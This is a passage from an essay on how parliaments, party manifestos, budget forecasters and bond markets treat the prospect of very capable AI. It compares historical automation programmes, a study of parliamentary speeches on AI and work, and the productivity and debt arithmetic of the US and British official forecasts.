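- a labour-saving technology is so widely useful that even new industries need few workers.

They think several of these conditions probably hold. They also argue that earlier waves of automation did less damage partly because working hours also fell, which spread the remaining work among more people.

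Unusually, Srnicek and Williams treat the 47–80% estimate as "the outer limit of a political project against work", and say that full automation is desirable whether or not it is happening. Fewer than a tenth of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed them, which they attribute partly to cheap labour. They want the state to hasten automation rather than prepare for it, by raising the minimum wage, subsidising machines that replace people, and funding research into such machines.

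The rest of the programme is a basic income, a weaker work ethic and a three-day weekend without a pay cut. When Srnicek presented the demands to a London audience in *Towards a Post-Work World* (2017), the weaker work ethic had become "an ethic of play". According to a review in International Socialism, the basic income had to be enough to live on, so that people could refuse low-paid or arduous work. It would therefore strengthen workers even if automation came later than expected.

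In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British political commentator Aaron Bastani predicted that automation would free people from work, solar power would supply abundant energy and asteroid mining would supply materials. Featherstone, in *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, says Bastani expected climate change, scarce resources, ageing, poverty and automation to combine to end capitalism within twenty years. Reviewers disagree about which of these matters most. Radical Philosophy's *Fully automated luxury barbarism* picks out unemployment caused by technology, while Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, calls climate breakdown Bastani's overriding concern.

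Bastani's policies are much more conventional than asteroid mining. They include universal basic services, which the state provides to everyone, along with worker-owned businesses, public banks and rapid decarbonisation. He also wants local councils to buy from local suppliers, as the English city of Preston does. A review in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, described these proposals as convincing but disconnected from the earlier chapters. Most of them would make equal sense to a socialist who expected no automation.

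No government adopted either book's programme. Britain's Labour Party, then led by Jeremy Corbyn, did promise in its 2019 manifesto to cut the average full-time week to 32 hours within a decade and to try out a basic income. It lost heavily in that December's election.

### Andrew Yang's campaign

Ghodsee's *Summer Reading* recommended Bastani's book to "all fans of Andrew Yang", an American entrepreneur who did not want to abolish capitalism. Yang sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and campaigned mainly on automation. He said that machines had already eliminated four million manufacturing jobs, many of them in the Midwestern states that elected Donald Trump in 2016, and that truck drivers, shop assistants and call-centre workers would lose their jobs next. His campaign claimed that one in three American workers risked losing their jobs to new technology within twelve years,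 by about 2030.

Yang's answer to automation was the Freedom Dividend, $1,000 a month for every adult citizen. For 230 million people, it would have cost about $2.8 trillion a year. He expected a 10% value-added tax to raise about $800 billion, and relied on economic growth, other taxes and welfare savings for much of the rest. People receiving certain benefits would have had to choose between those and the dividend.

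The payment was poorly matched to the job losses Yang predicted. A truck driver who lost a typical job would have received $12,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the old wage, and a driver who kept the job would have received the same amount. The dividend was easier to defend as a measure against poverty, and Yang also defended it that way. Elizabeth Warren, a rival candidate, disputed his account of past job losses in a televised debate in October 2019, saying that bad trade policy was the main cause.

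Yang also asked voters to worry about jobs disappearing when unemployment was around 3.5%, the lowest rate in fifty years. He outlasted several senators and governors, but won under 3% of the vote in New Hampshire and withdrew that night, 11 February 2020, with no delegates. Six weeks later, Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 for most adults in response to the coronavirus pandemic.

### The four programmes compared

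| Programme | Date | How machines change the economy | Main demands on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | None, but already under way | Workers lose wages, so nobody can buy what machines produce | Guaranteed income, public works, economic planning |
| *Inventing the Future*, 2015 | 47–80% of jobs automatable by about 2035, as an upper limit | General-purpose machines reduce the need for workers, if wages are high enough to make machines worth buying | Subsidies for automation, shorter week, basic income |
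| *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, 2019 | About 2040 | Automation and cheap energy end both work and scarcity | Basic services, public banks, decarbonisation |
| Yang's campaign, 2018–2020 | One in three workers at risk by about 2030 | Machines eliminate common jobs faster than people find new ones | $1,000 a month for each adult citizen |

None of the four programmes gave a probability for its prediction. Their demands also depended so little on timing that any of the predicted dates could have moved by a decade and left the programme almost unchanged. The 1964 signers thought the change had already begun and Bastani allowed twenty years for it, but both wanted the state to provide a living that didn't depend on a job. Plan A, by contrast, ties each of its measures to an expected level of AI.

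### What a politician could learn from 1964

A politician could reasonably conclude from the 1960s that when people blame machines for unemployment, the government should first check whether demand is too low. Eminent supporters are not enough to settle the matter, since the memorandum had many. The politician could also reasonably distrust anyone who claims that three years of productivity figures already show a revolution.

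But the commission never showed that machines cannot replace most workers. Congress had asked it only about the next ten years, and its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that it had not tried to deal with the distant future. Forecasting ten years ahead was easier then. Studies for the commission suggested that major discoveries could take about 14 years to reach the market and another five to have a large effect, so anything important for 1975 was probably already in development. AI companies now replace their leading models within months. Firms may still take years to reorganise around them, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but nobody in 2026 can list the systems that will be on sale in 2036.

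The type of evidence has also changed. In 1964 people saw unemployment and inferred that machines had become very capable, though weak demand could also explain unemployment. The signers repeated a claim by the Secretary of Labor that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high-school diploma, yet no machine of the time could have read a school textbook and written an essay about it. Researchers now test abilities directly, with software tasks and forecasting tournaments. Weak demand can't explain the large gains they find, which appear before comparable changes in the whole economy.

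Displaced workers may also have fewer other jobs to move into than they did in the 1960s. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and this was largely right at the time, because a redundant machinist could become a salesman or a hospital porter and no machine could do either job. If AI could do most intellectual work more cheaply than people, extra spending might create demand for more computers instead of more office workers. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) compares workers with horses. Horses remained strong and intelligent after engines arrived, but their numbers in America fell sharply from the 1910s, once an additional horse was no longer worth its feed. Susskind, in *A World Without Work*, accepts that earlier automation scares proved wrong but still thinks a lasting shortage of work is possible.

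None of this proves that the next warning about automation will be correct. Theobald was already arguing in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that machines that could almost repair themselves were "something completely new". Srnicek and Williams argued something similar shortly before American unemployment fell to its lowest level in half a century. People would also keep many physical jobs as long as robots lagged behind software, and might keep others because customers prefer a person.

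The commission's method would still help to distinguish unemployment caused by automation from unemployment caused by weak demand. If output grows quickly for several years and the people employers hire last still can't find work, weak demand is no longer a good explanation. In 1965 the answer was clear within two years of a tax cut. But the test detects a loss of work only after it has started, which would be late for a pension system that needs decades to change.

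## What parties said in 33 parliaments and in their manifestos

The automation programmes of 1964 to 2020 all promised people a living that didn't depend on having a job. Members of parliament hardly mention this idea today, even though AI can now do some office work. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments for talk about AI and work. Only about 125 speeches, or one in 12,000, proposed compensating people through income support or shorter working hours.

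### How the study worked

The speeches run from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT made generative AI famous, to April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used countries whose official records they could split into individual speeches, so the 33 parliaments aren't a random sample of the world's. They include those of the United States, Germany, India, Kenya and Singapore.

1. A keyword search in each parliament's language looked for terms about AI, automation and algorithms, and found 19,411 speeches. The search was deliberately broad, because a later step could discard irrelevant speeches but couldn't recover missed ones.
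2. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. In 3,076 of them the connection was direct, for example to wages or the surveillance of employees. In the others it was looser, for example to productivity.
3. The same model recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and what the speaker wanted done. A speech could receive two labels of each kind. The model saw the original text but not the speaker's party or the authors' hypotheses.

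On 538 speeches, the model and the lead human coder agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. In labelling the responses that speeches proposed, the model scored 0.878 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. A second coder labelled 190 speeches, many chosen because they were hard. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8%, and the score for responses fell to 0.828. The labels are accurate enough to establish a gap between 55% and 2%, but a gap of two or three points could be due to error. The checks also don't cover relevant speeches that the keyword search missed.

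Speeches that matched the keywords rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of these that were about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches. They were still rare at a time when AI companies were predicting systems that could do most jobs.

### What members of parliament proposed

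| Response | Share of proposals | What it includes | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling adoption | 55.2% | Help for firms, computing infrastructure, AI in public services | Economic growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workers' rights over automated decisions, bans, robot taxes | Copyright and protection for creative work and the media (36.1%) |
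| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy | Retraining employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | Income support (64.0%) |

Chueri and Törnberg found that parties argued mostly about whether governments should speed AI up or constrain it. Earlier research on automation implied that they would argue mainly about how to compensate people who had lost their jobs to machines. Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to matter less because AI's effects on employment were still unclear. They suggest that too few people have yet lost out to AI to form a group that demands compensation. If so, compensation could quickly become a larger issue once job losses are visible.

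The small share for compensation also suggests that few members expect very capable AI soon. A member who thought AI would do most intellectual work within ten years would have to ask what people will live on, and most answers fall under compensation. Training, which came up nine times as often, makes sense only if there will still be jobs to train for. This evidence is indirect, because a member could expect AGI in 2032 and still think that retraining is the only proposal colleagues would accept.

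The rules speakers proposed don't match their worries well. Job displacement and lost income made up 53.1% of what they said about threats, but the rules they proposed most often concerned copyright and creative work. Safeguards against displacement came second among the regulatory topics, at 27.2%, and rules for algorithms that manage workers came last, at 13.0%. Another 14.8% of what speakers said about threats concerned falling behind in the AI economy, and people with that worry want more AI. These topics come from an exploratory grouping of summaries, so they are less reliable than the main categories.

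### How the party families differ

Parties of the left and right gave AI and work similar amounts of attention. Liberals discussed it most, and greens and the radical left least, but the differences were small and uncertain. What the parties said differed much more. To compare families across countries, the authors modelled *p*, the share of a party's relevant speeches in a given year that used a particular label:

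log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + year + party family + country + party

The terms for year, country and party account for the topic's overall growth, differences between countries and differences between individual parties. The family term shows what parties in the same family, such as green parties, have in common across countries.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
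|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Adoption, with substantial support for regulation |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives | Opportunity in roughly 80–86%, threat in about a third | Adoption |
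| Radical right | Much the same, with slightly more talk of threat | Adoption |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because many speakers saw both a threat and an opportunity. The social democrats are in the middle because members who described a threat usually asked for rules, while those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment.

Radical-right members talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. This is surprising because several earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, so these parties could campaign against AI. According to Chueri and Törnberg, fear of falling behind other nations fits easily into a nationalist programme, whereas workplace regulation and stronger unions do not. They had also expected these parties to blame economic insecurity on immigration and elites.

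A simpler explanation is that the people with most to fear from AI may not be the radical right's voters. Some of the best-known evidence on those voters concerns industrial robots, which replace factory workers, while generative AI has mainly reached office work. The speeches contain no information about voters, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition members to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption, even in comparisons between parties of the same family, country and year. Governments have to answer for economic growth and public services, which gives them a reason to present AI as useful and manageable. The study doesn't show that taking office changes a party's position, but the record of Britain's Labour Party is consistent with that idea. In opposition, Labour promised binding AI rules, but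 its first legislative programme in government included no AI bill, according to Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*. An article in The Political Quarterly later described AI as increasingly central to Labour's search for growth and its plans to reform the state.

### Issue ownership

A party owns an issue if voters already trust it to handle that issue better than its rivals. The political scientist John Petrocik developed the theory of issue ownership in the 1990s. If voters trust conservatives more on crime, a conservative party gains whenever crime dominates a campaign, even if its opponents copy its policies. Parties therefore try to make elections about the issues they own.

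No party has an established claim to AI, so raising the subject is risky. A social democrat who warns about lost office jobs may convince voters that the problem is urgent but lose them to a party they trust more with the economy. Chueri and Törnberg cite research finding that parties often avoid digital technology issues when it is unclear which party owns them. Their own finding that no party family talks about AI and work much more than the others fits this, although ownership depends on voters' trust, which speeches don't measure.

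According to the paper, when parties do take up a new technology, they interpret it using the vocabulary, reputation and constituencies they already have. Conservatives and liberals have close ties to business and are used to talking about productivity, so they talk about AI in those terms too. Social democrats represent professionals who may gain from AI as well as workers who may lose, and they treat AI as another economic transition for the state to manage. The radical left already speaks for people in insecure jobs. Greens want democratic control of technology but also hope some of it will help the environment.

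This would explain much of the delay in planning for very capable AI. A party that sees AI as a question of competitiveness already has policies for that, such as research grants and faster planning permission. It can extend them to data centres without having to ask whether its assumptions about wages or pensions still hold.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. What parties said was consistent with their older positions, but that doesn't show how any party arrived at its view. Members of the radical left may simply have looked at AI and concluded that it would harm workers.

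### What the speeches can't show

The study measures talk about AI and work, not belief in AGI. Suppose one member of parliament predicts that AI will do most office work by 2032 and wants to fund pensions from company profits, while another wants six more months of unemployment benefit for illustrators. Both speeches would probably count as describing AI as a threat and proposing compensation, though only the first member assumes AI will be very capable.

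Chueri and Törnberg give no count of speeches that mention AGI or superintelligence. They plan to release their data when the article is formally published, and anyone could then search it for those words. The count would set only an upper limit on how many members discussed the idea in those terms, because some would be quoting a company or joking. The words can also mislead. In their 2024 platform, the Democrats promised to "responsibly develop, test, procure" and integrate "transformative AI" across the federal government. They seem to have meant useful software, not AI that would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution.

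The corpus also leaves out places where politicians might discuss very capable AI in more depth. It covers only full-chamber debates in lower houses, which excludes committee hearings, where AI researchers often testify, and the United States Senate, where Bernie Sanders has been among the loudest critics of the AI companies. Members' speeches also don't always match their votes.

### Party programmes from 2024 and 2025

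Party programmes are better evidence on this point because they include promises on pensions, taxes and immigration as well as AI, so a reader can check whether a party's view of AI affected its other promises.

The Democratic National Committee (2024) gave AI about 400 words in its platform, at the end of a passage on children's safety online, privacy and competition. It wrote that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It promised money for the AI Safety Institute, a government body, to develop ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. It also promised to ban AI voice impersonation and to give workers a say in how their employers use AI. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned on AI risk, found all the key themes of AI safety in the platform's rhetoric (*Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics*, 2024).

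The Democrats' chapter on immigration calls for more family and employment visas, including 250,000 extra immigrant visas over five years, and argues that a system last updated in 1990 doesn't meet the country's needs. It doesn't consider that very capable AI could raise or lower the number of skilled workers the country needs. The platform comes closest to the fourth degree of incorporation with a commitment that workers should "share fairly in any economic gains AI produces", but the Democrats attached no policy to it, such as a new tax or a public stake in AI companies. They treated AI as a separate issue, which is the third degree.

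The Republican Party's 2024 platform covered AI in 37 words. It listed AI under "Emerging Industries", between cryptocurrency and space, promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Democratic section on AI was longer, but each section took up roughly 1% of its platform. According to Gradient Flow's *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform*, the Democratic platform has over 41,000 words and the Republican one over 5,000.

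The Republicans also promised no cuts to Social Security, the public pension system, and no change to the retirement age. They said cheap energy, lower inflation and secure borders would bring an economic boom that would keep the system solvent. A party that expected very capable AI would have had a much stronger argument, since AI might make the country rich enough to afford the promise. It would also have had a new worry, because a payroll tax funds most of Social Security and AI might shrink payrolls. The Republicans raised neither point and treated AI as an ordinary industry, which puts them at the second degree.

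Raconteur's *Election 2024* (2024) found that all the major parties in Britain's July 2024 general election discussed AI at length in their manifestos, where technology had once been an afterthought. The governing Conservatives made the boldest claim. They predicted that AI would speed up human progress "just as the steam engine and electricity did in the 19th century", as quoted in Payment Expert's *Conservative manifesto* (2024). Taken literally, this is a forecast of transformative AI. Their main commitment was to continue investing more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, as Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reported. The law firm CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) found no indication of whether they would legislate on AI. Despite their forecast, the Conservatives treated AI as an industry, which is again the second degree.

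The Conservatives' manifesto left out superintelligence, but the party can't have been unaware of it. In October 2023 its leader, Rishi Sunak, had said in a speech that people might in extreme cases lose control of superintelligent AI, and a week later he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He called losing control very unlikely, so a manifesto without a plan for it didn't contradict him. There is rarely such a record of what a party leader has considered.

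Labour went further on regulation. *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of its manifesto, promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also offered the AI industry a National Data Library and fewer planning barriers to data centres. The rules put Labour at the third degree, but its investment plans show how limited the effect was. Labour allocated all £7.3 billion of its planned National Wealth Fund to ports, battery factories, steel, carbon capture and green hydrogen. There may have been good reasons to keep public money out of an industry with plenty of private investors. But a government that expected AI to move income from wages to profits might have wanted its wealth fund to own some of the companies that would profit.

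Labour and the Conservatives both promised to keep the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%. If AI pushed wages and prices down, pensions would still rise by 2.5% a year, while the government would collect less from taxes on wages. With fast growth and new taxes on profits, Britain might easily afford the increases.

Germany's coalition agreement of April 2025 carries more weight than a manifesto, because the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats negotiated it as their plan for governing. They wanted to bring at least one of the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, to Germany. They also agreed to hold the standard pension at 48% of average earnings until 2031. That guarantee protects pensioners as the population ages and fewer workers support each of them. It would protect them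 less well from the effects of very capable AI, because if earnings shrank as a share of national income, pensions would too. The coalition planned a commission on the longer-term future of pensions, which could take up this question, but the agreement's AI policy was an industrial policy and belongs at the second degree.

All five programmes predate most of the recent progress in AI, and in mid-2024 many experts thought AGI was decades away, so the parties had less reason to plan for it than they would today. This explains the speeches less well, because they continue into April 2026. By then, members were still proposing AI adoption and training far more often than any way to support people without work.

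## Official budget and growth forecasts

Parties that promise to protect pensions rarely work out the cost themselves. American parties depend on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares forecasts for Congress. British parties depend on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body that judges whether the government will meet its borrowing targets. Both have to estimate AI's effect on productivity, because a government collects more tax when each worker produces more.

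### What the two offices assume

In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the American economy to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Its main budget report predicts that productivity will grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, but that an ageing population will slow the growth of the labour force. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts CBO's allowance for AI at 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years, that would make the economy about 1% larger, which is less than it grows in an ordinary year.

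The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, which would make the economy about 12% larger after ten years than CBO projects. An AI productivity boost is a "linchpin" of the administration's case for lower interest rates, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). Even 3.0% growth would not be transformative, since the American economy grew faster than that every year from 1996 to 2000.

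British expectations are lower still. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, forecasts that output per hour will be growing by 1.1% a year by 2031, and attributes 0.2 percentage points of medium-term productivity growth to AI.

The OBR has looked for signs of a larger effect. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using some form of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3% in the preceding period. But growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less, and before the pandemic output per worker in information and communication was already growing by 5.6% a year.

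Forecasters also have reason to doubt predictions of faster growth. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) acknowledges that its forecasts had repeatedly been too optimistic, and that over ten years it had cut its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from about 2.2% to 1¼%. Estimates of past growth can also change. In September 2026, Britain's statistics office changed how it estimates working hours, which raised its figure for yearly productivity growth in 2010–2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%. That revision is three times the OBR's whole allowance for AI, although it hardly changed the figures for output per worker, which matter more for tax.

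### Scenarios that stay within past experience

A central forecast has to be a single path, so forecasters can include only a small effect from AI in 2031 and still take the possibility of very capable AI seriously. They usually explore such possibilities in separate scenarios. Both scenarios in the OBR's October report concern energy prices.

The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4% a year until the mid-2070s. The OBR notes that optimistic estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth reach 0.8 percentage points, while cautious ones fall below 0.2. Yet its "higher productivity" scenario adds only about 0.4 points a year for all causes, half the optimistic estimate for AI alone. In that scenario, the economy is 17% larger than in the baseline by 2075.

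The scenario is so mild because the OBR takes its alternatives from history. The higher one repeats the efficiency growth of the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and the lower one repeats that of the years since 2009. This is a sensible way to avoid inventing numbers, but it rules out any growth that Britain hasn't already experienced. The baseline also assumes that people keep working about as much as they do now, with unemployment just above 4% and a working week of about 32 hours until 2075. Corporation tax brings in 3.4% of GDP in every year shown after 2030.

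The OBR's report has a separate box on how AI might reduce labour's share of income, and with it tax receipts. The OBR treats this as a risk to its projections and does not change the baseline. CBO does not appear to have published a scenario with transformative AI. In December 2024 it discussed AI's possible effects on jobs, taxes and spending, but in general terms.

Ministers could ask for such a scenario. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the Chancellor would request one with AI-accelerated productivity. The Treasury minister Emma Reynolds replied that estimates of AI's effects were a matter for the OBR (Reynolds (2025), in *Economic Situation*). Asked in September whether the Chancellor assumed productivity gains from AI in her own modelling, Reynolds (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the government's spending on AI and again pointed to the OBR. This division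 of labour protects forecasts from politicians' wishful thinking, but it also means that ministers can call AI revolutionary without having to include effects on that scale in a budget.

The OBR's long-range projections do influence policy on other subjects. The October Budget replaced the "triple lock" on state pensions with a less costly version from April 2030. The OBR counts this change among the steps taken to address risks it had identified. A government willing to amend a popular promise because of costs in the 2070s might also respond to an AI scenario, if someone published one.

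### How forecasters arrive at a small effect

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity start by dividing the economy into tasks, such as drafting a contract or changing a bandage. They then estimate how many of these tasks AI can help with, how many firms will use it for them, and how much money each use saves:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving per task

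Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published a well-known example in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

1. About 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of labour costs on an affected task. Labour is only part of the cost, so the total saving is about 14%.
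4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 points a year.

The result is close to CBO's, but different inputs give a much larger one. If AI could help with 40% of tasks, and firms used it for half of those and saved 30%, productivity would rise by 6%, or about 0.6 points a year for a decade. If adoption took thirty years instead of ten, the same gain would add only 0.2 points a year. The speed of adoption also affects which government benefits. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that in 2025 the OBR put the possible boost at up to 0.8 points within ten years, but expected most of it in the second half of the decade, too late for the current Labour government.

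The method can also produce large estimates. Suppose AI could do tasks that account for 60% of all costs, at a tenth of the price. Something that used to cost $100 to produce would then cost $46, with $40 for the unaffected tasks and $6 for the tasks done by AI. The economy could produce more than twice as much with the same resources, provided that displaced workers could move into the remaining tasks. Spread over ten years, this would be growth of about 8% a year. The simple multiplication above would understate the gain, because it works only for small changes. Forecasters get small effects because they base the inputs on AI that already exists and on how quickly firms have adopted technology in the past. This is defensible for a five-year budget, but for a projection to 2075 it amounts to assuming that AI will hardly improve.

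### If AI also does the research

Cheaper tasks raise productivity once. When AI has taken over every task it can do, growth falls back to the rate at which people make new discoveries. Economists who expect much faster growth usually assume that AI would also do the discovering. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). A simple version of such a model is:

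growth rate of technology = *c* × *R* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research and *c* is a constant. The last term represents the idea that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If *β* is 2, for example, then each time technology doubles, society needs four times as much research to keep growing at the same rate.

With human researchers, *R* rises slowly, because training a scientist takes decades and populations are levelling off. With AI researchers, it could rise faster, because a richer economy could build more computers to run them and better technology would make each computer more productive. Growth would accelerate if every doubling of technology led to more than four times as much AI research, but would slow down again, despite the automation, if it led to less than that.

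The two kinds of estimate therefore differ mainly in what limits research. In the task-based estimate, AI makes existing work cheaper but discovery continues at its old pace, whereas in the research model the economy can use its own output to increase the supply of researchers. An economist can accept every number in Acemoglu's calculation for today's AI and still expect explosive growth later if AI replaces scientists.

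Physical experiments might prevent this. If AI did 90% of research work almost instantly but the other 10% took as long as before, research would go at most ten times as fast, which could still raise the OBR's long-run figure for efficiency growth from 1% a year to 10%. If half the work still took as long as before, because drug trials and wind-tunnel tests can't be hurried, research would at most double in speed, and growth might reach 2%. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was in software research, where experiments need only computers, so medicine and engineering could be much slower to follow.

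### What fast growth would do to public debt

Governments usually measure their debt as a share of GDP, which falls if the economy grows faster than the debt. Each year's debt follows from the last:

*d*(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*) × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) + primary deficit

Here *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* is the average interest rate on it and *g* is economic growth, both after inflation. The primary deficit is the government's annual borrowing excluding interest payments, also as a share of GDP.

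Suppose a country starts with debt of 100% of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 2% of GDP. If growth and the interest rate are both 1.8%, the fraction equals one and debt rises by two points a year, reaching 120% after ten years. The American position is similar, with the Congressional Budget Office expecting federal debt to rise from 100% of GDP to 120% by 2036, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

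Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. In the last column below, labour's share of national income also falls from 60% to 40% over the ten years. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 10%, so it loses revenue worth 0.15% of GDP for each percentage point of national income that moves from workers to owners. By the tenth year, the primary deficit has grown from 2% to 5% of GDP.

| Growth and interest rate | Debt after ten years | Debt if labour's share also falls |
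|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: both 1.8% | 120% | 137% |
| Growth 10%, interest rate still 1.8% | 61% | 74% |
| Growth 10%, interest rate rises in equal yearly steps to 10% | 89% | 105% |
| Growth 10%, interest rate 10% from the start | 120% | 137% |

Fast growth nearly halves the debt if interest rates stay the same, but has no effect on it if they immediately rise as much as growth does. The third row is more realistic, because a government pays the old rate on its existing bonds until they mature. A country whose bonds mature in thirty years would stay close to the second row for much longer than one that refinances its debt every year.

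The falling labour share makes debt worse in every row, even when the country becomes much richer. After ten years of 10% growth, output is about 2.6 times as large, total wages are 73% higher and tax revenue has more than doubled. The deficit appears because public spending in the example grows as fast as GDP while tax revenue grows more slowly. Raising the tax on capital income from 10% to 15% by the tenth year would bring that year's deficit back to 2%, though taxing capital might be hard if companies could move their profits abroad.

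Tax systems depend on wages to different extents. Income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax, bring in about 40% of British public revenue, although income tax also falls on some income that isn't wages. American Social Security relies even more heavily on payrolls, and its retirement fund is already due to run out of reserves in 2032. AEI reports that CBO expects the gap between spending on Social Security and Medicare and the payroll taxes and premiums that help pay for them to widen from 2.7% of GDP in 2026 to an average of 5.2% between 2047 and 2056. This projection doesn't depend on job losses from AI.

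How governments use the extra revenue from faster growth matters as much as the growth itself. ICAEW's *OBR long term fiscal forecast* (2026) reports that debt rises from 94% of GDP to 300% over fifty years in the OBR's baseline. Higher productivity lowers the final figure by about 120 percentage points if governments save the extra revenue. If they let spending keep pace with GDP, as it broadly has for the past fifty years, the OBR finds only a small improvement. Voters in a country growing at 10% a year would probably want more spent on public services such as hospitals.

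Beliefs about AI are relevant to decisions that governments face now. The OBR calculates that Britain could keep debt at 95% of GDP by 2075 if it immediately and permanently tightened fiscal policy by 3.8% of GDP, but that waiting until the early 2050s would raise the figure to 8%. A minister who was confident of very capable AI by 2035 might prefer to wait, since the country could be far richer by then. If the minister were wrong, the next generation would pay about twice as much each year. If the probability of such AI by 2035 is only one in five, it seems better to start tightening now and review the policy if growth rises sharply.

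### What interest rates suggest about investors' beliefs

Investors, as well as officials, might be planning for the wrong future. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in a January 2023 essay, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that bond investors didn't expect transformative AI soon. They reasoned that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if investors did.

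Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save today, and may want to borrow against that future income. When many people feel this way, lenders can charge more. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2040 has little reason to save either. So investors should demand higher rates whether they expect AI to go very well or very badly. Economists often write the relationship as:

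*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

In this formula *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is expected growth in consumption per person. *θ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a poor present and a rich future. British figures fit the formula if expected growth is ordinary. In early 2026 the real yield on government bonds maturing between 2040 and 2065 averaged about 2%, and the OBR expects GDP per person to grow by about 1.5% a year. With *θ* at 1, impatience of 0.5% and no extinction risk, the formula gives a real rate of 2%. If investors were sure of 10% growth, the real rate would be 10.5%.

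Chow, Halperin and Mazlish preferred bonds to share prices as evidence. Transformative AI could raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, so its effect on share prices is ambiguous. The companies that gained most might also not be listed on a stock market.

Low rates are better evidence against near-certainty than against a moderate probability. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years, and suppose that AI might raise growth from 1.5% to 10% after the first ten years. With the values above, the yield would be:

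| Chance that AI raises growth | Real yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 7.7% |

The yield rises slowly at first because the payment is worth most to people if AI has not made them rich, so the price depends largely on that scenario. Yields of about 2% are therefore hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's short timelines, but the effect of a 10–20% chance of very fast growth could easily go unnoticed among the other influences on bond prices.

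The formula also assumes that bondholders share in the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of a few AI companies, people who feared losing their jobs would save more, which would push rates down. Great uncertainty about the future also pushes rates down, because cautious people save in case things go badly. Bond prices might also fail to reflect AI's prospects. An investor who is right about AI can profit from falling bond prices only when other investors come to agree, and may lose money for years while waiting. Few professional investors are paid to hold such a position for a decade. This weakens the argument, but it would be odd if AI were easy to forecast and thousands of well-paid people had overlooked it.

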